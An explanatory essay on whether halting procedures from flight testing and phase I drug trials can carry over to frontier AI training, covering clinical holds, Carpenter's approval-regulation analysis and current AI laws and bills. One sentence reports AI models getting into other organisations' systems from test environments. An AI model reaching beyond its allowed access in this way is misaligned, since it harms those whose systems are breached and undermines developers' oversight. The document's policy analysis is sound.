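# Stop authority in flight tests, phase I drug trials and frontier AI training: how far the analogy holds

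## How testing is halted in flight tests, phase I trials and AI training

Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or body to halt a test programme before its next step. Flight tests of new aircraft and phase I trials, the first tests of a drug in people, have long relied on it. Both raise the risk in planned escalation steps, such as a higher airspeed or a larger dose. Between these steps are planned hold points, where someone must review the results before testing can continue. Many people want to govern the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in the same way. How far the analogy holds depends on how each of the three works in practice.

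### Flight testing

Every aircraft has an envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which it can safely fly. Before a new design flies, engineers can only estimate that range from calculation, ground tests and simulation. They then check it in the air by envelope expansion, moving gradually from conditions they already trust to more demanding ones.

A recent case is the X-59, an experimental jet that Lockheed Martin built for NASA to fly faster than sound with a quiet thump instead of a sonic boom. It first flew on 28 October 2025. NASA (2026) planned to begin the second flight by repeating a condition from the first, to confirm that the aircraft still behaved as expected after maintenance. The team would run functional checks at about 230 mph and 12,000 feet, and only then go on to 260 mph at 20,000 feet. The eventual target was 925 mph, or 1.4 times the speed of sound,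 at 55,000 feet.

Flight tests are divided into test points, each an exact combination of conditions at which the crew carries out a set action. A former NASA flight test engineer, writing on the IO Aero blog, gives the example of 33,500 feet and 520 knots, with the right wing ten degrees down and full wing tanks. Planners usually put the mildest points first, because a fault is easier to deal with in straight and level flight than in a violent manoeuvre. In that engineer's time, NASA also required a pilot to fly every point in a simulator before flying it in the aircraft. Project manager Cathy Bahm told NASA that the X-59 team instead went high and fast as early as it could, to investigate the riskier part of the flight envelope, and then flew lower and slower points while engineers worked through the findings.

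Before its first flight, the X-59 had to go through a series of reviews. A Flight Readiness Review board of NASA experts from outside the project studied the team's hazard analysis. Bahm told NASA that this stage is "not a pass-fail". The board gives the team a list of actions, which the team must resolve. A second board, of senior leaders from several NASA centres and Lockheed Martin, then considers the findings and the team's responses. It sends a recommendation to the director of NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California, who signs the airworthiness certificate. The last step is a technical briefing on the planned tests and their risks, given to a board under the centre's chief engineer. This board signs a flight request only after the team has addressed any issues the briefing raised.

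These briefings continue after the first flight. According to NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Armstrong Flight Research Center Annex*, they let managers reconsider the risks before each flight. They should cover the data from earlier flights, with particular attention to envelope expansion and unexpected results. The centre also grades every hazard that remains after precautions, using four levels for severity (the worst being possible death or permanent disability) and five for probability. A project manager can accept the lower-graded risks, but higher ones need the centre director's approval, and the highest may need approval from someone above the director. According to the Flight Test Safety Committee, a professional body, US Air Force safety review boards similarly label each test low, medium or high risk, and the label determines how senior the approving officer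 must be.

The team also fixes its limits before take-off. In a talk on the Flight Test Safety Committee's website, a pilot who flew the V-22, a tiltrotor aircraft, for 23 years explained how its testers did this for structural loads. They set a limit using failure analysis and data on parts that had failed, then set a warning below it, typically at about 80 per cent of the limit. It matters which quantity the team monitors. Test plans often build up weight and altitude separately, but the V-22's rotor loads depend on the load factor (how many times its own weight the aircraft must support in a manoeuvre) multiplied by gross weight and divided by a density ratio, which falls as the air thins. The same turn at the same weight therefore comes closer to the limit at high altitude.

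The V-22 testers ended a test if a measurement began to diverge from its predicted value, even if it had not reached a limit, because interactions with the aircraft's load-limiting software could make loads change very abruptly. They could tighten the restrictions that engineers and the Navy's airworthiness authority sent them, but not relax them.

During a flight, radio links carry measurements from the aircraft to a control room, where a specialist watches each group of measurements. Hashii and Thompson, in *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, give two purposes for this monitoring: keeping the test within its limits, and predicting from live data how the aircraft will perform at the next test point. They also recommend planned "stop and consider" discussions, for instance between tests at 80 per cent of the design load and tests at 100 per cent. These discussions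 are held to collect lessons, in addition to the formal safety reviews.

Flight crews and control rooms use fixed phrases, so that nobody has to work out in the moment what a call requires. SFTE's *Telemetry Control Room and Radio Communications*, a guideline from the Society of Flight Test Engineers, includes these:

- "Cleared for", followed by a test point or condition, gives the crew permission to proceed to it. Routine operations do not need clearance; the briefing settles which points do.
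- "Hold" keeps the aircraft at its present condition. "Stand by" does the same while the caller takes more time.
- "Stop test" or "knock it off" ends a test point that will not yield useful data, for example because the crew flew it incorrectly. The aircraft need not change its flight condition.
- "Abort", said three times, is the emergency call. The crew stops at once and recovers to safe flight as soon as possible.

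The pilot, the ground operator (often the test conductor, who runs the test from the control room) or the crew of a chase aircraft may call an abort. The ground operator may do so even if nothing has visibly gone wrong, when a loss of data makes it impossible to confirm that the flight is safe. An engineer without a radio asks the operator to make the call, though a team can arrange beforehand for a particular engineer to make it directly. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Standard Calls MFTC r2*, an abort means returning to the "heart of the envelope", with discussion only after the aircraft is in a safe configuration.

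Usage differs between organisations. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Flight Test Brevity Codes* warns that testers often disagree over what "terminate", "abort" and "knock it off" mean, and asks each team to define the terms in the briefing and practise them. It adds that saying the wrong thing is better than saying nothing when a call is this urgent.

The pilot has final authority over the aircraft's safety in flight. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Tutorial Flight Test Crew Resource Management Part 2* describes controllers who learned during a flight that the home airfield had lost its emergency services. They took a minute to think, briefly told the pilot about the change and asked whether he was comfortable continuing. A pilot can thus decline a test point that the control room has cleared, and a test conductor can withhold clearance or end the point. The review boards act between flights,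 by recommending against the next one or refusing to sign for it.

The X-59's second flight, on 20 March 2026, ended with such a halt. Test pilot Jim Less took off at 10:54 in the morning and saw a system warning in the cockpit several minutes later. After a call to return to base, the aircraft landed at 11:03. The team had planned to fly for about an hour and reach higher speeds and altitudes, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Second Flight Ends Early After In-Flight Warning*. NASA (2026) reported that investigators traced the false warning to faulty installation of the indicator's instrumentation, which the team corrected before the third flight. Nobody treated the early landing as a mistake, because the crew had followed the procedure for a warning, which applied whether or not the warning was true.

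The X-59 team reached a larger hold point in late May, when it reviewed its progress before starting supersonic flights (NASA, 2026). By then the aircraft had reached 43,000 feet and Mach 0.95, and strain gauges throughout it had recorded the forces on its structure. *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that it passed the speed of sound on 5 June. A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). Some halts last much longer. The V-22 programme paused for 24 months after several accidents around 2000, the pilot told the Flight Test Safety Committee's audience. The team used the time to work through single, double and triple failures of the aircraft's systems and to rebuild its emergency procedures.

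### Phase I trials

In a phase I trial the escalation step is an increase in dose. The participants are usually healthy volunteers, who get no medical benefit from the drug. Cancer trials are the main exception. They enroll patients because many cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy people.

A standard way to set the starting dose for healthy volunteers, described in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is to take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, convert it into a human equivalent by body surface area, and divide the result by a safety factor of at least ten. For example, if the highest such dose in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, dividing by the rat conversion factor of about 6.2 gives a human equivalent of about 8 milligrams per kilogram, and dividing by ten gives 0.8. A 60-kilogram volunteer would start on no more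 than about 48 milligrams. When a drug acts in a new way, or on a target that animals may not share, researchers often start lower still, at the smallest dose they expect to have any biological effect in people.

Volunteers are dosed in small groups, or cohorts, each assigned a single dose level. A typical cohort of healthy volunteers has eight members, six of whom receive the drug and two a placebo. One person receives the drug first, often on the same day as one who receives the placebo, and the staff watch both, commonly for at least 24 hours, before dosing the rest. This practice, called sentinel dosing, spread after a trial of the antibody TGN1412 in London in March 2006. Staff there gave six men the drug about ten minutes apart, and all six became critically ill.

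After the whole cohort has had its dose, an observation period follows. The protocol, the trial's written plan, sets the length of this period and the findings that count against raising the dose. In cancer trials the decisive finding is a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect that is probably due to the drug and severe enough, under the protocol's definition, to weigh against a higher dose. The period for counting these is often the first treatment cycle of three or four weeks.

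The best-known rule for turning the count into a decision is the 3+3 design, which treats three patients at a dose and then applies the following steps:

- If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients receive the next higher dose.
- If one of the three has one, three more patients receive the same dose. The trial goes up only if none of the additional three is affected, so that the total is one in six.
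- If two or more patients at a dose are affected, whether among the first three or among all six, escalation stops.

The researchers then usually return to the dose below, and treat more patients there if only three have received it. The highest dose at which no more than one patient in six is affected becomes the maximum tolerated dose. The rule has long been popular partly because it is easy to apply at a bedside, but cohorts this small give only a rough measure of risk. A dose that would cause such a toxicity in 30 per cent of patients has about an even chance of passing. Many newer trials use statistical models that draw on the results from all the doses tested so far.

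Several people and bodies can stop a phase I trial. A volunteer may leave at any time. The investigator, the doctor who runs the trial at a site, can stop giving the drug to one participant or to all of them. The sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, sets up a safety committee that reviews the data from each cohort and decides whether the next dose may go ahead. In early trials, the committee often includes the sponsor's own medical staff and the investigators. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve the trial before it starts and can suspend or end its approval if the researchers depart from its requirements or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. US rules also require the sponsor to discontinue the trials within five working days of concluding that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk.

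Before the first dose, a sponsor must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA, including the animal data, the protocol and details of how it makes the drug. Under federal regulations (21 CFR 312.40), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold or gives permission sooner. If the FDA does not respond within the 30 days, the trial may begin without its explicit approval, provided that the ethics board has agreed.

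A clinical hold is an order from the FDA to the sponsor that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. Section 312.42 sets out the grounds. For a phase I trial they are:

- participants face, or would face, an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the investigators lack the necessary scientific training and experience;
- the investigator's brochure, which summarises for the doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
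- the application does not contain enough information for the FDA to assess the risks;
- in a trial for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, the sponsor excludes men or women who have the disease only because the drug might harm their fertility or their future children.

The FDA can also impose a hold for poor scientific design, but only in phases II and III, when a trial's plan is clearly unable to meet its stated objectives.

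While a proposed trial is on hold, nobody may receive the drug. In a trial under way, the sponsor may not start new participants on the drug, and participants already taking it must stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Before imposing a hold, the agency tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless participants face an immediate and serious risk. It can impose a hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. The trial may resume only with the FDA's permission, and the agency must answer within 30 days of receiving the sponsor's complete response to the problems it raised. A hold therefore shifts the burden from the FDA, which must act to prevent a trial, to the sponsor, which must satisfy the FDA to restart it.

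### Frontier AI training

A frontier AI model is a very large network of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Development begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data, mostly text. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, a program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The company's first opportunity to halt the run is before it starts, when the company commits the chips.

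During the run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training. Checkpoints mainly let engineers resume from a recent copy when chips fail or the error jumps. They also allow a hold point, where the company can pause the run, test the saved copy, and later resume, change course or abandon the model.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Post-training, the later stages that shape a model's skills and behaviour, makes it usable. Trainers show the model examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Much of a model's ability to carry out long tasks with software tools comes from post-training, which usually proceeds in rounds. A halt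 could come between any two rounds, or between pretraining and the first round.

Evaluations run alongside training and test what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A developer's policy or a law may set a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Evaluators can test checkpoints as well as the finished model, but an early checkpoint may need some post-training before it will attempt the tasks at all. A low score before that post-training is weak evidence of what the model could do later.

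The company often uses the finished model internally before releasing it to the public. Employees may use it to write code, run experiments or help train its successor, sometimes giving it access to the company's own systems. A halt at this stage means withholding the model from staff or limiting what it can access, and it must come before internal use begins to prevent the risks of that use. Public release may start with a few customers. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can still withdraw access after release, but it cannot recall copies of the weights once it has published them for anyone to download. At most of these points, the decision to stop is mainly the company's.

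The table sets the three practices side by side.

| Field | A step | Measurements | Who can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | The next test point, or the next block of flights at higher speed or altitude | Loads, vibration, handling and the state of the aircraft's systems, against limits and predictions | Pilot, control room and chase crew in flight; review boards and senior managers between flights |
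| Phase I trials | The next participant after the first, or the next cohort at a higher dose | Side effects, vital signs, blood tests and the level of the drug in the body | Investigator, sponsor and its safety committee, ethics board, FDA |
| Frontier AI training | More pretraining, another round of post-training, or wider use of the model | Prediction error, evaluation results and behaviour in use | Mainly the developer |

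## The argument for stopping AI development in the same way

The case for extending stop authority to AI is an argument from analogy. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. Nobody can fully know the hazards of the next escalation step before taking it.
2. In flight tests and phase I trials, the power to halt between steps keeps harm small.
3. AI development also moves in steps into unknown territory.
4. Therefore, the same power would keep the harm from AI development small.

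The first premise is hard to dispute. TGN1412 had looked safe in monkeys before it made six men critically ill. The second is overstated, because some of the safety attributed to halting comes from other precautions. Engineers run simulations and hazard analyses before a first flight, and drug researchers do animal studies and apply a tenfold safety factor before a first dose. The tests also expose very few people, perhaps one pilot or a cohort of eight, which limits the harm even if the halt comes late. Halting clearly contributes to safety in both fields, but that is no reason to expect it to work as well in a field without the other precautions.

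### Who has argued from flight tests and drugs

In December 2023 the news site Breaking Defense published *The Right Stuff for AI*, an opinion piece by Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former Air Force flight test engineer. O'Connor offered AI developers and regulators lessons from flight testing. He wanted standards that cover the human operator as well as the machine, and tests built on realistic tasks. He also recommended envelope expansion. An AI system's envelope would set out where people should use it and how it may behave there. Software limits could enforce the envelope, or at least alert operators when the system crossed it.

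O'Connor expected this to be difficult. An AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and may shift if the system keeps learning. The same input can also produce different outputs, so bad behaviour can occur well inside the region that testers thought safe. He did not settle whether the difficulty comes from the nature of AI, a lack of measuring instruments or a lack of experience. He did not propose an outside body with the power to halt a programme. His article therefore supports the third premise, that developers can approach AI's unknowns in steps, more than it supports the conclusion.

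Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, drew on drug regulation instead. In a podcast released on 6 October 2026, he proposed that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports that he compared this to the FDA's requirement, which drug companies spend about a billion dollars to meet, and said AI should face at least as much. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he came across the idea at a closed briefing for US senators, and he wanted independent assessment so that developers would no longer judge their own products.

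Hinton's proposal applies to releasing a model, not training it. It resembles the last step in drug regulation, when a company applies to sell a drug. A clinical hold can come much earlier, before the first volunteer takes the drug. Under a rule that applied only at release, a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. In the same interview, 虎嗅网 reports, Hinton said that AI development would not stop. He has also called for restraint at an earlier stage, saying in a 2023 remark quoted by the scientist Gary Marcus that developers should not "scale this up more" until they knew whether they could control it. In September, Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton had joined calls for a slowdown.

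The White House briefly considered a gate like the one Hinton described. In May 2026 its economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of a possible order requiring companies to prove new models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker and set up voluntary federal vetting for up to a month before release, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported.

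Critics of such gates mostly object to their economic effects. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could hold back the whole economy, and that large firms could afford the paperwork while start-ups and university laboratories could not. It adds that drug-style approval does not suit tools that produce speech, which the US Constitution protects. These objections would apply even if halting worked as well for AI as it does for drugs, because they concern whether a halt is worth its drawbacks, not whether it would keep harm small.

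### Carpenter's analysis of approval regulation

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined what an "FDA for AI" would require. He revised the analysis later that year with Carson Ezell. Their paper, *An FDA for AI?* (2024), defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further.

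A regulator's power to veto products and its power to dictate how firms test them reinforce each other. It can dictate the tests because firms need the results to win approval. It usually sets a higher standard than a firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. A drug company also earns most from its newest products and will need the same regulator's approval for the next one, so it has reason to behave well now.

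A drug regulator can identify the product and the firm, measure the risks, and see that development and testing are taking place. Carpenter found that frontier AI fits these conditions badly in several respects.

The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule, but it is much less clear when an AI model counts as new. Further training can change a model's abilities, and so can software that lets it act in new ways. If the legal definition is too broad, inspectors must cover so many models that they miss dangerous ones, and if it is too narrow, dangerous models escape inspection. Models that can create other models would make both problems worse. A loose definition also makes evidence harder to combine, because reports would cover many differently modified models, whereas the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who all took the same molecule.

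It may also be unclear which organisation to hold responsible. The company that deploys a model is often not the one that trained it, and may lack the expertise and access to test it properly. Drug regulators can rely on firms' compliance departments, as well as on doctors, insurers and courts. In banking, US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in May 2022. Carpenter and Ezell found no comparable oversight of AI developers.

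Carpenter gave particular weight to uncertainty about the harms themselves. He illustrated it with a simple model from insurance, in which the total harm by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ

where *n* is the number of harmful events up to that time and each *Y* is the cost of one event. To use the model, a regulator must know roughly how often such events happen and how their costs vary. For liver damage caused by drugs, a century of medical research has supplied both. For an AI system that seizes control of a power grid, one of Carpenter's examples, there is no comparable record.

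In some cases people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. In others they cannot even complete the list, and they may then assume that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and Ezell point to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", which means describing in detail harms that have not yet happened, using war games and even fiction. But he warned that an imagined catastrophe should not by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

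This uncertainty is a greater problem for approving a product than for halting a test between steps. The FDA can ask for large trials before a drug goes on sale, but a phase I safety committee must decide whether to continue after seeing only a handful of people. Sentinel dosing is useful because a drug may do something that nobody predicted. A halt helps only if harm appears while it is still small and someone recognises it. AI might meet both conditions even if nobody could put a probability on catastrophe.

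Carpenter also considered risks that spread. A drug shelved after failing in trials is unlikely to hurt anyone. An unreleased AI model can still do harm if someone steals its weights or develops a similar model. For this reason Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run, before certain changes after pretraining, or to operate a data centre that trains and stores regulated models. Such rules would give external stop authority over training to a regulator that the developer neither employs nor can overrule. Because the harm could cross borders, and developers could move to countries with laxer rules, common minimum standards would matter more than they do for drugs.

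Lastly, a regulator has to know what developers are doing. A company can train a model without announcing it, although outsiders may be able to detect the amount of chips, money and electricity that a very large run requires. Even drug regulators have trouble enforcing their requirements. Carpenter cites an analysis of 85 follow-up studies that companies had committed to for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

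Carpenter still thought the model worth keeping as an option. He and Ezell say their list of problems is not "an impossibility result", because policy or changes in the industry could create the missing conditions. The FDA's powers took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the US government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but gave it no veto over new ones. Congress added review before sale in 1938 and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, while scientists were working out how to test for safety and effectiveness. By starting with lighter rules such as registration and incident reporting, AI regulators could learn what a stronger system would need. Carpenter also expected experiments with AI rules to be easier to reverse than those in medicine, where firms, professions and regulators have adapted to one another over decades.

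Regulation can also produce the knowledge it depends on. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If so, weak regulation partly explains the ignorance about AI's hazards, so that ignorance is a poor argument against stronger regulation.

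Carpenter acknowledged that learning by experience has a limit, because the most severe harms may be hard to recover from. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the 1938 law followed a scandal over a medicine that killed children. Congress could respond because the country's institutions were intact. Regulators might not have that chance after a large enough AI disaster.

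### How to judge the analogy

Counting similarities and differences does not settle whether an analogy holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such arguments: a source resembles a target in some known ways and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Here the sources are flight tests and phase I trials, the target is AI development, and the further feature is that halting keeps harm small.

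The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. Reading across the table shows how the two compare. Reading down a column shows how the features of one side relate to each other, for example whether one causes another. Three terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes describe the comparison:

- The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, such as unknown hazards at the next step.
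- The negative analogy consists of the known differences. For example, people can copy a model but not a test flight.
- The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Whether AI hazards give early warning belongs here, at least until someone has examined the evidence.

Counting the entries would be a poor way to judge the analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Having a moon does little to explain why Earth has life, so finding moons elsewhere adds little to the case. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* argues more generally that the fact that two things share many properties does not, without further premises, support the claim that they share another particular one.

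Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has a theory of analogy that fills this gap. Under it, anyone arguing from an analogy must first explain how the known features support the conclusion in the source case, then check that no important difference breaks that connection in the target case.

Bartha illustrates this with a series of British court cases. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a consumer who fell ill after finding a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, because the manufacturer could have foreseen the harm and the consumer had no opportunity to examine the contents. Another court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. The principle did not protect a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift has little in common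 with ginger beer, but those differences had no bearing on the duty, whereas the workman's opportunity to examine the crane removed part of the reason for it.

A difference between AI training and the older fields matters only if halting works in those fields because of the feature that AI lacks. The title of Faisal Hoque's article *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug* describes a real difference, but it counts against a halt during training only if copies of the model have already left the developer's control.

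### Six conditions and three verdicts

To find the features that matter, one can follow a halt in a flight test or phase I trial from the order to its effects. Six conditions emerge:

1. *An authority able to order a halt.* Someone must have the power to stop the programme, and the people running it must obey. Otherwise, evidence of danger has no effect unless the developer chooses to act on it.
2. *Separable steps.* The programme needs hold points, and each step must be small enough that a single one is unlikely to lead straight from safety to disaster.
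3. *Hazards that show in time.* There must be a warning sign, a measurable change that appears before serious harm and early enough to act on. Without one, the people at the hold point have no reason to stop.
4. *A halt that restores safety.* Stopping must bring the test to a safe state, in which the hazard is no longer growing. An aircraft can return to the heart of its envelope, and a volunteer's body usually clears a drug after the last dose.
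5. *People at risk who agreed to it.* Some exposure happens before any halt. Test pilots and trial volunteers have accepted it, but a bystander, someone exposed without having agreed to take part, has not.
6. *Rivals who do not simply carry on.* Grounding one aircraft protects its pilot whatever other manufacturers do. If a competitor's product could cause the same harm to the same people, stopping one developer may achieve little.

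Consent is on the list because it helps to justify the harm that halting fails to prevent, whereas the other items make a halt more effective. It also tends to keep that harm small, since few people volunteer.

Most of Carpenter's concerns correspond to one or more of these conditions. If nobody can say when a model counts as new, it is hard to tell where one step ends. An authority cannot halt work that developers can hide. Stolen weights could put bystanders at risk, and the hazard could keep growing after a halt. His concern about combining data from identical products matters less here, because phase I committees already make decisions with very little data.

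When AI training fails to meet a condition, the difference can matter in one of three ways. It may defeat the argument, because halting could not work however well people organised it. This would be true if a hazard did all its damage before any measurement could reveal it. The difference may instead weaken the argument, because halts would still prevent some harm but less reliably than in the older fields. Or it may be a gap that people could fill, for example by creating a law, an instrument or an inspectorate. Spending is a gap of this third kind, because AI companies could decide to spend more. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, mxschons estimates that quality and safety measures take up 50 to 90 per cent of drug development costs, but only a low single-digit percentage of spending at AI companies.

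Flight tests and phase I drug trials do not meet the conditions perfectly, so it would be unfair to require AI training to do so. Doctors have used the 3+3 trial design for decades, though it measures risk only roughly. How well the analogy holds may also depend on the stage of development, since halting before internal use faces different obstacles from halting during pretraining. But meeting one condition well cannot always make up for failing another. A regulator with full authority to stop development would still not know when to use it if no warning sign appeared.

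If the argument failed on any condition, the case for halting AI development could not rest on the record of flight tests and drug trials, but this would not show that developers should be free to continue. The first premise would still stand, and if halting between steps could not contain an unknown hazard, that would be a reason not to take the next step at all.

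## Who has the power to order a halt

A halt needs someone who can order it and whom the developer will obey. Proposals for overseeing AI often involve weaker powers than that. Four powers are easy to confuse:

- *Inspecting* means finding out what a developer is doing, through documents, interviews, tests of its models or access to its systems.
- *Advising* means telling the developer, and perhaps the public, what the inspection found and what ought to change. The developer can ignore the advice.
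- *Blocking release* means keeping a finished model from customers.
- *Stopping training* means halting a run that is under way or forbidding the next one.

Only the last matches the FDA's clinical hold, which can stop a drug trial before or after the first dose. A regulator that can only block release cannot stop a company from training a model or using it internally, so it could not have prevented several recent incidents that happened at that stage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

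### Laws in force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives state officials no right to test a model and no power to block or halt its training or release. The law's main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

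SB 53's requirement that a company comply with its own framework comes a little closer to a power to halt training. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so if a company's framework promised to suspend training at a certain capability threshold, the company could be fined for continuing past it. However, the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

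New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The bill legislators first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated a version without that ban.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the most power of the three. It sets extra duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can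 fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the act's threshold for systemic risk, which may be before training ends. But the act does not cover models used only for research and development before they go on the market, and it gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run. The prospect of losing European customers might persuade a company to stop one.

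### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the United States has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of independent directors oversees the arrangement and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

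The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its board committee's first meeting. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

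Unlike most of the laws, the accord covers training directly, but it provides only for inspection and advice. Of the bodies it creates, the board committee is the most likely to have the power to order a halt, because a company's directors can overrule its chief executive. The committee would still be internal to the company, much like the safety committee that a drug company sets up for its own trial.

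### Bills before Congress

In September 2026, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let them challenge a blocking decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, which would give the government some access before release.

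In bipartisan talks on AI safety, US senators considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Stronger proposals followed in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Both would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

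The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, limit how fast capabilities may grow or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". If those inputs include computing power, such a limit would restrict training. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halt orders would take effect almost immediately, while most of the draft's other measures would take effect after 18 months.

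A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would also have to cover the training that would produce such a system. Unlike a clinical hold, a permanent ban would not allow work to resume. For models short of superintelligence, any halt would depend on the new department's powers.

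The table compares these instruments and the embedded evaluators now working at Anthropic. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Inspect | Advise | Block release | Stop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Documents and incident reports | Annual reports | No | No, though breaking a company's own framework can bring a fine |
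| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Documents and incident reports | Annual reports | No | No |
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the EU | No express power |
| White House Accord | Signed; voluntary | Auditors whom the companies hire | Yes | No | No |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Talks stalled in September | In dispute | In dispute | Yes | No |
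| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Independent organisations | Yes | Yes | No |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent organisations | Yes | Yes, through licences | No |
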